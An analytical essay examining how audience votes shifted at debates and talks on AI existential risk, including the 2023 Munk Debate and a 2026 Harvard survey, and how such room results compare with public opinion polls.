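Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording, outlines the debaters' arguments. Tegmark argued that superhuman AI might pursue goals that clash with people's, obey a malicious owner, or outcompete people until they handed over control. Bengio thought machines could overtake people in anywhere from a few years to a few decades. LeCun agreed that such machines were possible but expected engineers to start with something as smart as a mouse and make each version safe before building the next. Mitchell thought the fears were unfounded speculation that distracted from present harms such as disinformation.

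### How the vote went

Before the speeches, the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, asked people to scan a QR code and vote on their phones, warning that the hall's Wi-Fi might not handle the load. The result was 67% for the motion and 33% against, so the figures include no undecided voters.

Griffiths also asked whether people might change their minds during the debate, and 92% said they might. In the LessWrong post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, Karl von Wendt (2023) reports that Griffiths called this extraordinary and possibly a record. But the question is ambiguous. Von Wendt wrote that he would have answered no, and a reader objected that this was no way to find out the truth. He replied that he would have changed his mind if he'd heard something astonishing, but hadn't expected to. Some people in the hall probably took the question as asking whether they were open-minded,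 which few people like to deny.

After the closing statements, nobody could get the voting page to work. Griffiths asked for a show of hands to compare with the earlier 67%, but he couldn't see a clear majority. He promised that everyone who had bought a ticket would receive a ballot by email within 24 hours, and called the debate a draw for now.

The video that von Wendt watched ended with an email vote of 61% for the motion and 39% against. Munk Debates later posted a final tally of 64% to 36%.

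Sources differ even on the size of the official win. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the swing as 3%, while Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog post from the following week, reports that the sceptics gained 4%. Rounding could explain the difference. If support fell from 67.4% to 63.6%, for example, the drop would be 3.8 points, which rounds to 4, but the published figures would be 67% and 64%, which are 3 points apart.

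### How many people changed their minds?

On 28 June, Munk Debates (2023) promoted a news story about the result by stating that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. This confuses the net swing with the share of people who switched, which can be larger because switches in opposite directions cancel out. The story had appeared in The Hub, a Canadian news site that lists Griffiths as its executive director (The Hub, 2023), so the error can't be blamed on an outsider who didn't know how the votes worked. The Walrus, a Canadian magazine, had made the same mistake about the whole series when it reported that between 3% and 25% of spectators typically switch sides.

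If the same people voted both times, between 3% and 69% of them changed sides. The upper figure would require all the original opponents to become supporters while 36% of the audience moved the other way, which is very unlikely but consistent with the two totals.

They don't show which side was more persuasive either. Each row of this table starts with 67% support and ends with 64%:

| Supporters who switched | Opponents who switched | Audience who changed sides | More persuasive side |
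|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 4% | LeCun and Mitchell |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | Neither |
| 15% | 21% | 17% | Bengio and Tegmark |

The middle row shows the less popular side's usual advantage. When a tenth of each camp switches, the motion loses 6.7 points and gains 3.3, which takes it from 67% to 63.6%. In the last row, Bengio and Tegmark win over a larger share of the opposing camp than LeCun and Mitchell do, but still lose the official vote.

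A switching rate of about 10% is plausible for a Munk audience. After the 2018 debate on populism, which had no net swing in the hall, the organisers asked online viewers whether their opinions had changed. According to HuffPost Canada (2018), 88% said they hadn't, so about 12% didn't give that answer. If 12% of each camp had switched in the AI debate, support would have fallen to 63%. This is only a rough guide, because people watching at home may be easier or harder to persuade than people who bought a ticket.

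### Who returned a ballot?

All those calculations assume that the final tally describes the people who were in the hall. If the email ballots came from a random sample of the audience, the usual 95% margin of error would be

margin = 1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 ÷ *n*) × √((*N* − *n*) ÷ (*N* − 1))

where *n* is the number of replies and *N* is the size of the audience. The last part makes the margin smaller as the replies approach a full count. Munk Debates didn't say how many people replied. NOW Toronto put attendance at the 2018 debate, in the same hall, at about 3,000, and using that for *N* gives these margins:

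| Replies | Margin of error | Likely support in the whole hall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.3 points | 55–73% |
| 250 | 5.7 points | 58–70% |
| 500 | 3.8 points | 60–68% |
| 1,000 | 2.4 points | 62–66% |
| 2,000 | 1.2 points | 63–65% |

If fewer than about 740 people replied, a quarter of the audience, support in the hall could easily still have been 67%. But if 2,000 replied, chance would be unlikely to explain the drop.

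The replies weren't a random sample, though, because people chose whether to answer the email. Suppose nobody in the hall changed their mind, and 35% of the motion's supporters and 40% of its opponents sent back a ballot. The final tally would be 64% to 36%, as published. Such a small difference in response rates could have many causes. Opponents may have been keener to reply because they were in the minority and wanted to be counted. Collecting more replies wouldn't help if the two camps kept answering at different rates.

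The bias could also have hidden a larger shift towards the sceptics, because people who left the hall less worried about AI might not have bothered to vote the next day.

The 61% in the video was presumably a partial count, which suggests that the timing of the replies mattered. If half the ballots had arrived by then, the other half must have been 67% in favour to bring the total to 64%. In that case, the people who replied late voted as the whole hall had before the debate, and the early replies account for the entire swing. The 61% may also have been a mistake.

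One advantage of the delay was that people had time to think before voting, which some critics of debate votes have asked for. But they also had time to talk to friends and read other people's opinions, and any change in their votes that resulted would count as an effect of the debate.

### What did a vote for the motion mean?

In his closing statement, Tegmark told the audience that they didn't have to be certain to vote for the motion. He and Bengio were only arguing that the risk wasn't zero. By that standard the sceptics had already conceded, because they called the risk negligible and accepted that nobody could prove it was zero. LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million.

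Most people don't use "poses a threat" that way. Few would say that asteroids pose a threat to their holiday plans. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and finds that alarming could still vote against the motion, and be counted as a sceptic, if they hear it as "AI will probably destroy us". A voter who puts the risk at only one in a thousand could vote for the motion if they hear it as "AI could conceivably destroy us".

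The audience may also have understood "existential threat" differently in the two votes. Griffiths read out a definition from Nick Bostrom only after the rebuttals, well after the first vote. It covered the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent destruction of its potential. A listener who had first taken the term to mean a serious danger to jobs or democracy might then have voted against the motion without becoming any less worried. One of von Wendt's readers suspected that the 67% in the first vote mostly reflected a general feeling that new technology is scary and needs regulation, and that gene editing might have scored about the same. But the definition also includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control, which could have won the motion some votes.

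LeCun's argument is particularly hard to turn into a vote. He accepted that advanced AI needed careful engineering to make it safe, as jet engines had, and he was confident that engineers would manage it. Bengio replied that anyone proposing solutions must believe there is a problem. A listener who agreed with everything LeCun said could vote for the motion, because a danger that engineers will probably avert is still a danger, or against it, because the disaster won't happen.

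The motion also set no time limit, so someone could accept Mitchell's argument that superintelligence was not coming in the foreseeable future and still think AI research would threaten humanity in a hundred years.

### How the swing compares with other Munk debates

Three points is a small swing for this series. In the published results up to November 2026, 33 debates have a winner or a declared draw. The median swing is 6 points, and 14 debates, including this one, swung by 3 points or less. The side against the motion has won 20 times and the side for it 11 times. If each side were equally likely to win, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time, so the gap is weak evidence that arguing against a Munk motion is an advantage.

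The largest swings, of 28 points, came in a 2013 debate on whether men are obsolete and a November 2026 debate on whether liberalism has failed America. The published results also list a 22-point swing in a 2016 debate on refugees. Taibbi called his side's 19-point win in 2022 the most decisive in the series' history, and The Varsity agreed it was the largest, but it ranks fourth on these figures.

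The AI result looks even smaller next to Drutman's results from Intelligence Squared, where motions on science and technology had a median shift of 15.3 points.

The share of the audience who say they are open to changing their minds doesn't seem to predict the swing. In 2018, that share was 57% and the swing was zero. In 2022, it was 82% and the swing was 19 points. The AI debate had the highest share of the three, 92%, but a swing of only 3 points.

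The organisers mistakenly announced the 57% from 2018 as that debate's final result. Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump, had argued for the motion, against the conservative commentator David Frum. Since Bannon had started with 28%, this looked like a 29-point swing, which would still be the largest in the series. The Toronto broadcaster Steve Paikin joked that the Russians must have hacked the computers, because he couldn't believe that Frum had lost 30% of the hall.

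Griffiths told HuffPost Canada that the organisers were using live electronic voting for the first time, having always used paper ballots. The person operating the screens had put up the wrong slide. Griffiths said that no data had been lost and that the organisers had emailed the correct figures to 50,000 members. CTV News reported that some people on social media still insisted Bannon had won. One commenter complained that the numbers had been confusing all night, with Griffiths announcing one result while the screen showed another.

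The organisers also had to correct their count for the next debate, on China, in May 2019. Three of the six debates in the published results from November 2018 to June 2023 therefore had a wrong or failed count. Given that record, the AI tally could easily be out by three points, and it had already changed by that much between the video and the website.

### Laughter and applause

Applause at the end of a speech is very weak evidence of who won this debate, because Griffiths told the audience to clap when a speaker's countdown clock reached zero. Each of the four debaters gave an opening statement, a rebuttal and a closing statement, so each side was due six rounds of applause whatever it said. Video Highlight's times for some of the changes of speaker suggest that three of these rounds came at about 42:17, 45:08 and 47:50, after the rebuttals by Tegmark, LeCun and Bengio. These times are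 for the full video and may not match the podcast, which Munk Debates' *Be it Resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat* (2023) lists at 1 hour and 33 minutes.

Applause while a clock was still running would be better evidence of approval. Laughter would be most interesting in the open discussion, which lasted about 40 minutes, because Zhang and colleagues found that eventual winners tended to get more laughs in that part of a debate.

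Both sides made remarks that could have worked as jokes. In the rebuttals, Bengio responded to a comparison between fear of AI and belief in a teapot flying between Jupiter and Saturn. He said that nobody had evidence of the teapot, whereas everyone could see AI improving. In the discussion, a debater pointed out that a more intelligent Hitler would not have been an improvement. Griffiths probably got some sympathy when the voting failed and he proposed to judge the raised hands by "visual AI", meaning his own eyes.

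Video Highlight's summary leaves out audience reactions, and von Wendt describes the raised hands but doesn't mention any laughter. Neither account shows whether any of these lines got a laugh. Someone could count the laughs for each side from the soundtrack, but Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the count would be weak evidence of who won.

### Did LeCun and Mitchell persuade people?

The sceptics arguably won, because every sign of support for the motion after the debate was below the original 67%. The raised hands looked close to even, the first email figure was 61%, and the final one was 64%.

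Von Wendt's account is also useful because he sided with Bengio and Tegmark. He had expected them to win easily and still thought their opponents had the weaker arguments, but he found LeCun and Mitchell quite convincing as speakers. He suspected that their disagreement with each other helped them. Mitchell dismissed the danger completely, which made LeCun look like a moderate whom unsure listeners could safely support, while Bengio and Tegmark held almost identical views. Mitchell also made familiar points, such as that every new technology causes a panic, whereas few people have heard why a very intelligent machine might understand what people want and not care.

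One of his readers thought Mitchell's confidence also helped her, and that calling science fiction a distraction from real harm sounds like common sense. Other viewers found the case for the motion weak. On the podcast MLST, Tim Scarfe and David Foster complained that Tegmark had given no credible account of how AI would cause human extinction.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The two email figures presumably include many of the same ballots, so they aren't independent evidence of a shift. Von Wendt skipped to the end of the video and saw the 61% before watching the debate, and people who already know that a side gained votes tend to find reasons why it was persuasive. Scarfe and Foster were commentators explaining why they disagreed with Tegmark, which doesn't show that anyone in the hall changed sides.

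The show of hands would be the sceptics' best evidence if it were reliable. If each side had persuaded the same share of the other camp, a tie from a starting point of 67% would have required half of each camp to switch, which is implausible. A real tie would therefore mean that LeCun and Mitchell had been much more persuasive than their opponents. But von Wendt could count only the people behind the stage, who were in view of the camera, and there is no reason to think they were typical. Some supporters may also have kept their hands down while still trying to load the voting page.

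The final tally is much easier to explain if neither side was more persuasive. Equally persuasive debaters would have produced about the same result if a tenth of each camp had switched sides. Open to Debate says about 32% of its own audience members switch. At that rate, equally persuasive debaters would have cut support for the motion to 56%, so the final 64% would count as a success for Bengio and Tegmark.

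A side can lose ground with a listener who thinks it made the better case. One of von Wendt's readers thought LeCun and Mitchell had the best points and wished the organisers hadn't invited Tegmark, but came away closer to Bengio's view because the sceptics had only said things the reader already knew and agreed with.

The draw that Griffiths announced on the night fits the evidence better than the official win for the sceptics. The debate had neither a working voting app nor matched voters, and Epstein would call a three-point margin a tie even with both.

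## What have other votes in AI risk audiences shown?

In June 2011, twelve years before the Munk Debate, the trading firm Jane Street Capital hosted a private debate on AI with a before-and-after vote. In *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2011) argued about an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI improves its own design and so gets better at making further improvements. Yudkowsky thought that a small project could find a few deep insights into how minds work and then quickly overtake everyone else. Hanson thought that no single project was likely to get that far ahead, because innovation comes from many small improvements in many places.

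Hanson's *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011) gives the exact motion, which was that whoever starts an intelligence explosion will quickly control a much larger share of their world than the pioneers of farming and industry did. People could vote against it without believing that AI is safe. Hanson told the audience that Yudkowsky might be right and that somebody ought to be working on the possibility. At the end, Yudkowsky said he and Hanson hadn't discussed whether a change spread across many projects might also be bad for humans.

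Just before the first vote, neither debater was sure of the motion's wording. The moderator told people to vote for it if they expected the first movers to gain a larger lead than first movers did in earlier revolutions. Yudkowsky offered "highly centralized" as shorthand, and Hanson objected that there had to be a cut-off somewhere.

Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson against it. The first vote was 45 for and 40 against, and the second was 32 for and 33 against. Hanson wrote that he had "won" (his quotation marks), although his side had lost seven votes, compared with thirteen for Yudkowsky's side.

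In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011), a LessWrong discussion, a reader noticed that twenty fewer people voted the second time, while the lead moved by only six votes. The reader doubted that anyone could name a winner with so many votes missing. But the moderator had mentioned "a lot more undecided people", so many of the missing voters were apparently still in the room. The moderator got a laugh by saying that fewer people had an opinion after compelling arguments from both sides. Hanson told the audience that they should be undecided.

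The totals are consistent with nobody switching sides. If nobody did, 29% of Yudkowsky's supporters and about 18% of Hanson's stopped taking a side. The moderator asked people to write their names on the first ballot, so if they also signed the second, the organisers may have been able to pair the ballots and check whether anyone switched. Signed ballots are less private, though, and some people may not have wanted colleagues to know their views.

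Hanson didn't think the result revealed much about him, because "contrarians usually 'win' such debates". He had also gained ground in his earlier debate with Bryan Caplan, where the vote went from 42–10 against him to 25–20 against him. His explanation fits that debate better than the one at Jane Street, where he was hardly a contrarian, since he started with 47% of the people who had taken a side. If Hanson and Yudkowsky had been equally persuasive and 30% of each camp had switched, Yudkowsky's share would have fallen by less than two points. It fell by nearly four, from 53% to 49%, but in a vote this small a few people could account for the difference.

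One LessWrong reader thought the debate's main effect was to make people less sure, because they heard new points from the other side, but admitted that this might be wishful thinking. Another reader, who had spent at least 20 hours reading Hanson and Yudkowsky's earlier written debate, doubted that 90 minutes was enough.

The debate also sounded different online than it did to the people who voted. Several online listeners found Hanson more effective, and one noticed that he was much louder than Yudkowsky in the recording, probably because of the microphone's position.

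### Shows of hands

At the Munk Debate, Yoshua Bengio cited a range of 10% to 50% from another informal vote. At a workshop, he had asked a group of researchers for a show of hands on a question about superhuman AI. The researchers worked on reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems through rewards, and most knew little or nothing about AI safety. In his LessWrong post on the debate, Karl von Wendt reported the range as Bengio's estimate of existential risk, and Bengio corrected him in a comment.

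The two probabilities can be very different, because superhuman AI might arrive and do no such harm:

risk from superhuman AI = chance that it arrives × chance of catastrophe if it does

A researcher who gave superhuman AI a 50% chance of arriving, and a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe if it did, would put the risk of catastrophe at 5%. Another who raised a hand for the same 50% could put the risk at zero. Von Wendt's mistake was easy to make, since the whole evening was about existential threats and a listener would naturally apply any percentage to the motion. Even in his correction, Bengio called the range "my" estimate, though it came from a show of other people's hands.

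*Some thoughts from a university AI debate*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a debate in which a participant asked who in the audience thought AI was an existential risk. The author remembered about two thirds of the students raising their hands, but warned that they weren't a representative sample. The question was about existential risk but, like the Munk motion, set no threshold for how large a risk would count.

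### The Harvard survey

The best figures come from an event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026, where Nate Soares spoke. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and the two men wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book the event was about. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after.

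Soares made his case for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin had collected objections from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. He asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align with human goals than earlier kinds of AI, since they learn from human data. The audience therefore heard objections to Soares's case, but not from a debate opponent.

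People answered the surveys anonymously through a QR code or web address. For the main question, they estimated how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", choosing from seven answers that ranged from "under 5%" to "above 95%". They were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference. They also said how confident they were in their estimate and whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

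About 180 people attended. The first survey got 129 responses and the second got 113, but only 89 people completed both. Kestin and Soares based their main results on these 89, whose answers they could match across the two surveys.

They calculated averages by counting each answer as the middle of its range, so "60–80%" became 70%. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The same rise would result if about 28 people had each moved up one 20-point range and everyone else had kept the same answer.

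The median rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only 6.4 points and is a better guide to how far the group moved. With 89 people, the median is the 45th answer when they are put in order. It can only jump from one range to the next, and it does so as soon as enough people cross a single boundary.

Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 gave the same answer twice. Kestin and Soares compared two explanations for the 35 changes. In one, each person who changed was equally likely to go up or down. In the other, the chance of going up was 29 in 35, the proportion they had observed:

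(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734

The results were therefore about 3,734 times as likely under the second explanation. This ratio somewhat overstates the case for that explanation, because the researchers took its figure of 29 in 35 from the results themselves. Even so, luck is a very poor explanation for such a lopsided split.

The people who knew least beforehand moved the most:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Same | Went down | Mean change |
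|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 points |

The one remaining person had heard nothing about the arguments before, and went up.

The ten "experts" had described themselves that way when asked how much they had heard or read, so they weren't necessarily AI researchers. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections, such as the one about language models. That is possible, but only two of them changed their answers, and the other eight had probably heard the arguments before.

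People also became more confident in their estimates, with 31 moving up a five-point scale and 7 moving down. Confidence rose most in the group with only a little familiarity. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority was already 93% and rose to 96%, while the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

### What matching adds

A debate-style vote on whether the risk was at least 40% would have shown support rising from 57% to 65%, a net swing of 8 points. Those totals would not have shown that 39% of people changed their answers, or that those who went up outnumbered those who went down by almost five to one. A person who moved from "5–20%" to "20–40%" would have counted as voting the same way twice.

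Matching also mattered at Harvard because 40 people completed only the first survey and 24 completed only the second. If the 89 who did both had averaged 50% each time, the 40 had averaged 40% and the 24 had averaged 60%, the mean of all responses would have risen from about 47% in the first survey to about 52% in the second. The organisers could have reported a rise of five points, almost as large as the real one, even if nobody had changed their mind.

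Without matching, the familiarity results would also have been misleading. In the second survey, people who knew more about the arguments gave lower estimates (a rank correlation of −0.25), which on its own could suggest that learning about AI risk makes people less worried. But the matched answers show no significant relationship between familiarity and estimates before the event. The difference appeared during the evening, because newcomers raised their estimates and the others mostly kept theirs.

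This finding has its own weakness, because Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only in the second survey, after people had spent an hour hearing about the subject. Someone who had just changed their mind might decide that they hadn't known much before and tick "a little". If many people did this, newcomers would look easier to persuade than they were.

### How much of the change was persuasion?

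The survey had no control group, such as a similar audience that answered the same questions before and after a talk on something else. Some people will answer the same question differently an hour later, whatever they heard in between. But this should lower roughly as many answers as it raises. Even if it explains all six people whose answers went down, it would explain only about six of the 29 whose answers went up.

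Pressure to agree is harder to rule out, because it would shift answers in the same direction as a good argument. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt they should report a higher risk after the talk. The surveys were anonymous, which should have helped, but people can still want to please a speaker who won't know how they answered.

Kestin and Soares also note that people whose estimates rose tended to become more confident (a rank correlation of 0.29). They take this as evidence that people really updated their beliefs. It isn't very strong evidence, since a listener swayed by a speaker's confidence would probably also report both changes.

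Some people may have read the question differently after the talk. It asked them to assume that nobody would seriously interfere with AI companies, which a person filling in a form beforehand could easily skip over. Soares then spent the evening on what would happen if companies carried on. Afterwards, the same person might have taken the assumption seriously and given a higher number without becoming more worried about what will actually happen. Caplan had a similar complaint about people who learned during his immigration debate what the motion literally meant.

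Self-selection limits who the result applies to, because these people chose to spend an evening on a book whose title is about everyone dying. Kestin and Soares had adapted their question from a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median answer of 5%, compared with 50% at Harvard before Soares spoke. The survey didn't include the assumption about interference, and AI had advanced a lot by 2026, but a gap that wide must be partly due to who attended.

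The matched group was also only half of the audience. If the other 91 people didn't change their minds, the average rise across the whole room was about three points. People who were bored or annoyed by the talk had less reason to fill in a second survey, so the average for the whole room could well be lower than 6.4.

Nobody knows how long the change lasted, because Kestin and Soares didn't survey people again. They also had an obvious interest in showing that the event worked, since Soares was the speaker and Kestin led the conversation on stage. To their credit, their paper reports the results for the group that moved away from Soares and lists many of the survey's limits. It would be better if someone with no stake in the book ran the next survey.

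Still, 9 of the 15 people who knew only a little about the arguments went up and none went down. Soares probably persuaded some of them that evening, though the survey can't show how many still agreed with him a month later.

### Debates about AI's promise

Audiences have shifted more in other AI debates, but on different questions. On 9 March 2016, Intelligence Squared US held a debate in New York on the motion "Don't trust the promise of artificial intelligence". The computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the writer Andrew Keen argued for it, and Martine Rothblatt and James Hughes argued against it. Support for the motion rose from 30% to 59%, opposition fell from 41% to 30%, and the undecided share fell from 29% to 11%.

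The vote was not on extinction, and Scientific American's *Is Artificial Intelligence Being Oversold?* treated the debate as one about hype. An attendee who wrote about the evening for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) recalled that Lanier mocked *Terminator* scenarios and that the winning side worried mostly about jobs and the culture surrounding AI. Someone could have voted for the motion because they thought the technology was too weak to be worth the fuss.

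The result surprised the attendee, who thought the motion's double negative had confused people. Some may have first voted against the motion, thinking this was the vote against AI, and then corrected themselves. The attendee preferred the losing side's arguments, and Hughes had co-founded the institute, so this explanation came from someone sympathetic to the losing side. Confusion could still explain part of the gain, but the drop in opposition accounts for only 11 of the 29 points. The other 18 match the fall in the undecided share. Unless the wording also led many people to tick "undecided", most of the gain probably came from people who hadn't made up their minds.

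*How to Turn NPR Fans Into Artificial Intelligence Cynics* (Matsakis, 2016) describes the audience as largely white and middle-aged. The woman sitting next to Matsakis abstained from the first vote because she didn't know much about AI, and fell asleep before the debate ended. As a journalist who had written about the promise of future technology, Matsakis first voted against the motion, but switched sides by the end.

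Online viewers voted the other way, with 40% supporting the motion and 60% opposing it, according to Vice, which also published the article. The 40% was 57 votes, so about 140 people voted, and a few dozen more votes could have changed the result.

In May 2025 Lanier was on the winning side again, this time with the author Nicholas Carr. The Free Press' *A Free Press Debate on Artificial Intelligence in San Francisco* reports that 900 people came to hear whether the truth would survive AI. At the start, 68% thought it would. Lanier and Carr persuaded 23% of the audience to switch to their side. Their opponents evidently won over some people too, though fewer, so the net swing must have been smaller than 23 points. A comedian opened the evening with jokes about Google, and any count of the debaters' laughs would have to exclude laughs at those jokes.

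The Soho Forum matches its voters, so it seems well placed to do better, but the votes on its AI motions have been hard to interpret. The November 2023 motion was that AI threatens humanity's survival and that government must actively address the threat (Soho Forum, 2023). A libertarian who was terrified of AI might have voted against it because of the second claim. The January 2026 motion was that AI would bring enormous net benefits to nearly everyone (Soho Forum, *Past Events*). People could have opposed it because they feared for their jobs.

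The table puts the debates with published figures beside the Harvard survey.

| Motion or question | Audience | First ballot | Second ballot | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first movers in an intelligence explosion will control a much larger share of their world than earlier pioneers did (2011) | Private event at Jane Street Capital | 45 votes for, 40 against | 32 for, 33 against | About 4 points to "against", ignoring the undecided |
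| Don't trust the promise of AI (2016) | Intelligence Squared US, New York | 30% for, 41% against, 29% undecided | 59% for, 30% against, 11% undecided | 29 points to "for" |
| Will the truth survive AI? (2025) | 900 people in San Francisco | 68% yes | 23% of the audience switched to "no" | Towards "no", by less than 23 points |
| Is the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment at least 40%? (2026) | 89 matched people at Harvard | 57% yes | 65% yes | 8 points to "yes" |

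Kestin and Soares didn't ask the Harvard question in that form. The figures come from adding up the people who chose the higher ranges.

In all four debates, the side that started with less support gained. The pessimists started behind and gained in 2016 and 2025, while Yudkowsky in 2011 and Bengio and Tegmark at the Munk Debate started ahead and lost ground. These results could mean that audiences become more worried when they hear about jobs and truth, and less worried when they hear about superintelligence taking over. But the less popular side's usual advantage could produce the same pattern even if the subject made no difference.

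That advantage can't explain the size of the 2016 result. Among people who had taken a side, support for the motion rose from 42% to 66%. If the two teams had been equally persuasive, with 30% of each camp switching sides, support would have reached only about 47%. Either Lanier and Keen persuaded far more of the audience than their opponents did, or the undecided already leaned toward their side.

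## Do reactions in the room match public opinion?

The audiences at these events were not chosen to represent the public, so their votes need to be compared with a poll, preferably one that used the same question. The best match uses a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. It called on the world to give the danger of human extinction from AI the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Kestin and Soares put the statement to their Harvard audience and compared the answers with two earlier surveys that had used it.

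| Who answered | When | People | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voters, in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute | July 2023 | 1,001 | 70% |
| Harvard undergraduates, in a student association's survey | 2024 | 273 | About 40% |
| Harvard audience, before Soares spoke | March 2026 | 89 | 93% |

If the first two groups were random samples, their margins of error would be about three and six points, so chance can't explain gaps this wide. The people at Harvard who skipped a survey can't explain them either. Even if all of them had disagreed, about 46% of the whole room would still have agreed, a higher share than among the undergraduates.

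The two Harvard figures describe very different people, so they don't show a before and after for one university. Only 4 of the 89 people in the audience were undergraduates, while 45 worked outside academia and 13 had retired. The organisers had advertised the talk mainly to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and to a bookshop's mailing list, and it began at 6 p.m. on a Wednesday.

Opinion also moved between the surveys, especially among young people. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Harvard undergraduates would probably agree with the statement more often now than in 2024, though a similar 20-point rise would take them only to 60%.

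### How much selection would it take?

A little arithmetic shows how strongly self-selection would have to work to produce the Harvard figure. Suppose a share *p* of some wider population agrees with a statement, and people who agree are *k* times as likely to turn up and answer as people who don't. The share *r* who agree in the room then follows from

*r* ÷ (1 − *r*) = *k* × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

With 70% agreement outside and 93% inside, *k* is about 5.7, which is plausible for a talk on extinction. Starting from the undergraduates' 40%, *k* would be about 20, which is much less plausible and suggests that they are the wrong comparison group for this audience. The years between the surveys also explain some of the gap, so the real values of *k* are probably lower.

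TED's main conference costs thousands of dollars to attend, which rules out most of the public and favours people from business and technology. This doesn't necessarily make the audience less afraid of extinction. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect*, 41% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race, as were 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry. But the second group includes people in roles such as help desk support, and investors and founders may think differently.

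A private dinner that Leberecht attended during TED's 2023 conference suggests that reactions in the room do not match public opinion. Half of about 150 guests said they were "only excited" about AI. Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, and only 9% to 11% chose that answer in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Anyone who is only excited should also be more excited than concerned, so the guests were at least four times as likely as the public to be more excited than concerned. They answered in front of one another, which may have raised the share who said they were only excited, but probably not by 40 points.

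A ticketed debate draws a self-selected audience, even though it promises both sides. People at the Munk Debate on AI had to live near Toronto, pay for a seat and want to spend an evening hearing four experts argue. The organizers also email their members, so many people in the hall probably liked debates in general and had no special interest in AI.

### When the percentages happen to match

In the first vote at the Munk Debate, 67% of the audience said that AI research poses an existential threat. A month later, 70% of American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, and the AI Policy Institute also reported that 76% thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. These similar percentages don't establish that the audience was a fair sample of the public.

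But very different populations can fill a hall with the same percentage:

| Support in the wider population | How likely supporters are to attend, compared with opponents | Support in the hall |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Twice as likely | 67% |
| 67% | Equally likely | 67% |
| 80% | Half as likely | 67% |

An organiser can't tell from the vote alone which row applies. A survey of the people who considered buying a ticket and didn't would help, but nobody seems to have done one for the Munk Debate.

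The questions also differed. The Munk motion was about whether a threat exists, while the Center for AI Safety's statement was about what governments should prioritize. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could reject the motion and still want governments to try to prevent it. The Toronto audience had to choose yes or no, and the voters in the polls were American. Some of these differences would widen the gap between the figures and others would narrow it, so a gap of three points is mostly an accident.

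### What the latest polls ask

Polls on extinction disagree with one another by far more than three points, because small changes in wording change what people are agreeing to.

| What people said | Who | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhat or very concerned that a technology will end the human race | Americans, polled by YouGov | 41% |
| AI is likely to make humanity extinct | Registered voters, May–June 2026 | 27% |
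| AI is one of their two top issues | The same voters | 6% |

The 27% and 6% figures come from a poll of 3,008 voters for the magazine The Argument, presented in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). The title is a little harsh, since people can care about something without ranking it above the cost of living. The 41% figure covers any technology, not only AI, and people can be concerned about an outcome without thinking it likely.

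The 6% figure shows the clearest difference between the public and an audience, because hardly any voters put AI near the top of their list, while everyone at a talk on AI has set aside an evening, or at least a conference slot, for it. Even if the same share of both groups believes that AI could kill everyone, the people in the audience have probably thought about it more and may be more willing to act on it.

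Questions about the pace of AI give steadier results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% of adults chose "too quickly" in February and 2% chose "too slowly". YouGov (2026) got 71% and 2% on a similar question in May, and in a later poll found that majorities of Democrats (71%), Republicans (66%) and independents (59%) said AI was advancing too quickly. The two pollsters' "too quickly" figures are within eight points of each other, which makes them a fairly sound benchmark, but none of the audiences at Harvard, TED or the Munk Debate voted on the pace of AI. Someone could also answer "too quickly" out of fear for their job, without considering extinction.

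Whether Americans are becoming more worried also depends on the question. The share who told Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited was 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026, a change small enough to be due to chance. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that over roughly the same period, the share who told Quinnipiac University's poll that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points to 55%. Neither Pew's question nor Quinnipiac's mentions extinction.

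### Has the laughter faded?

One simple reading of the recordings is that people laughed at AI risk in 2023 and stopped once they began to take it seriously. White House press briefings seem a good place to test this, because reporters raise the subject in the same room and the official transcripts mark laughter.

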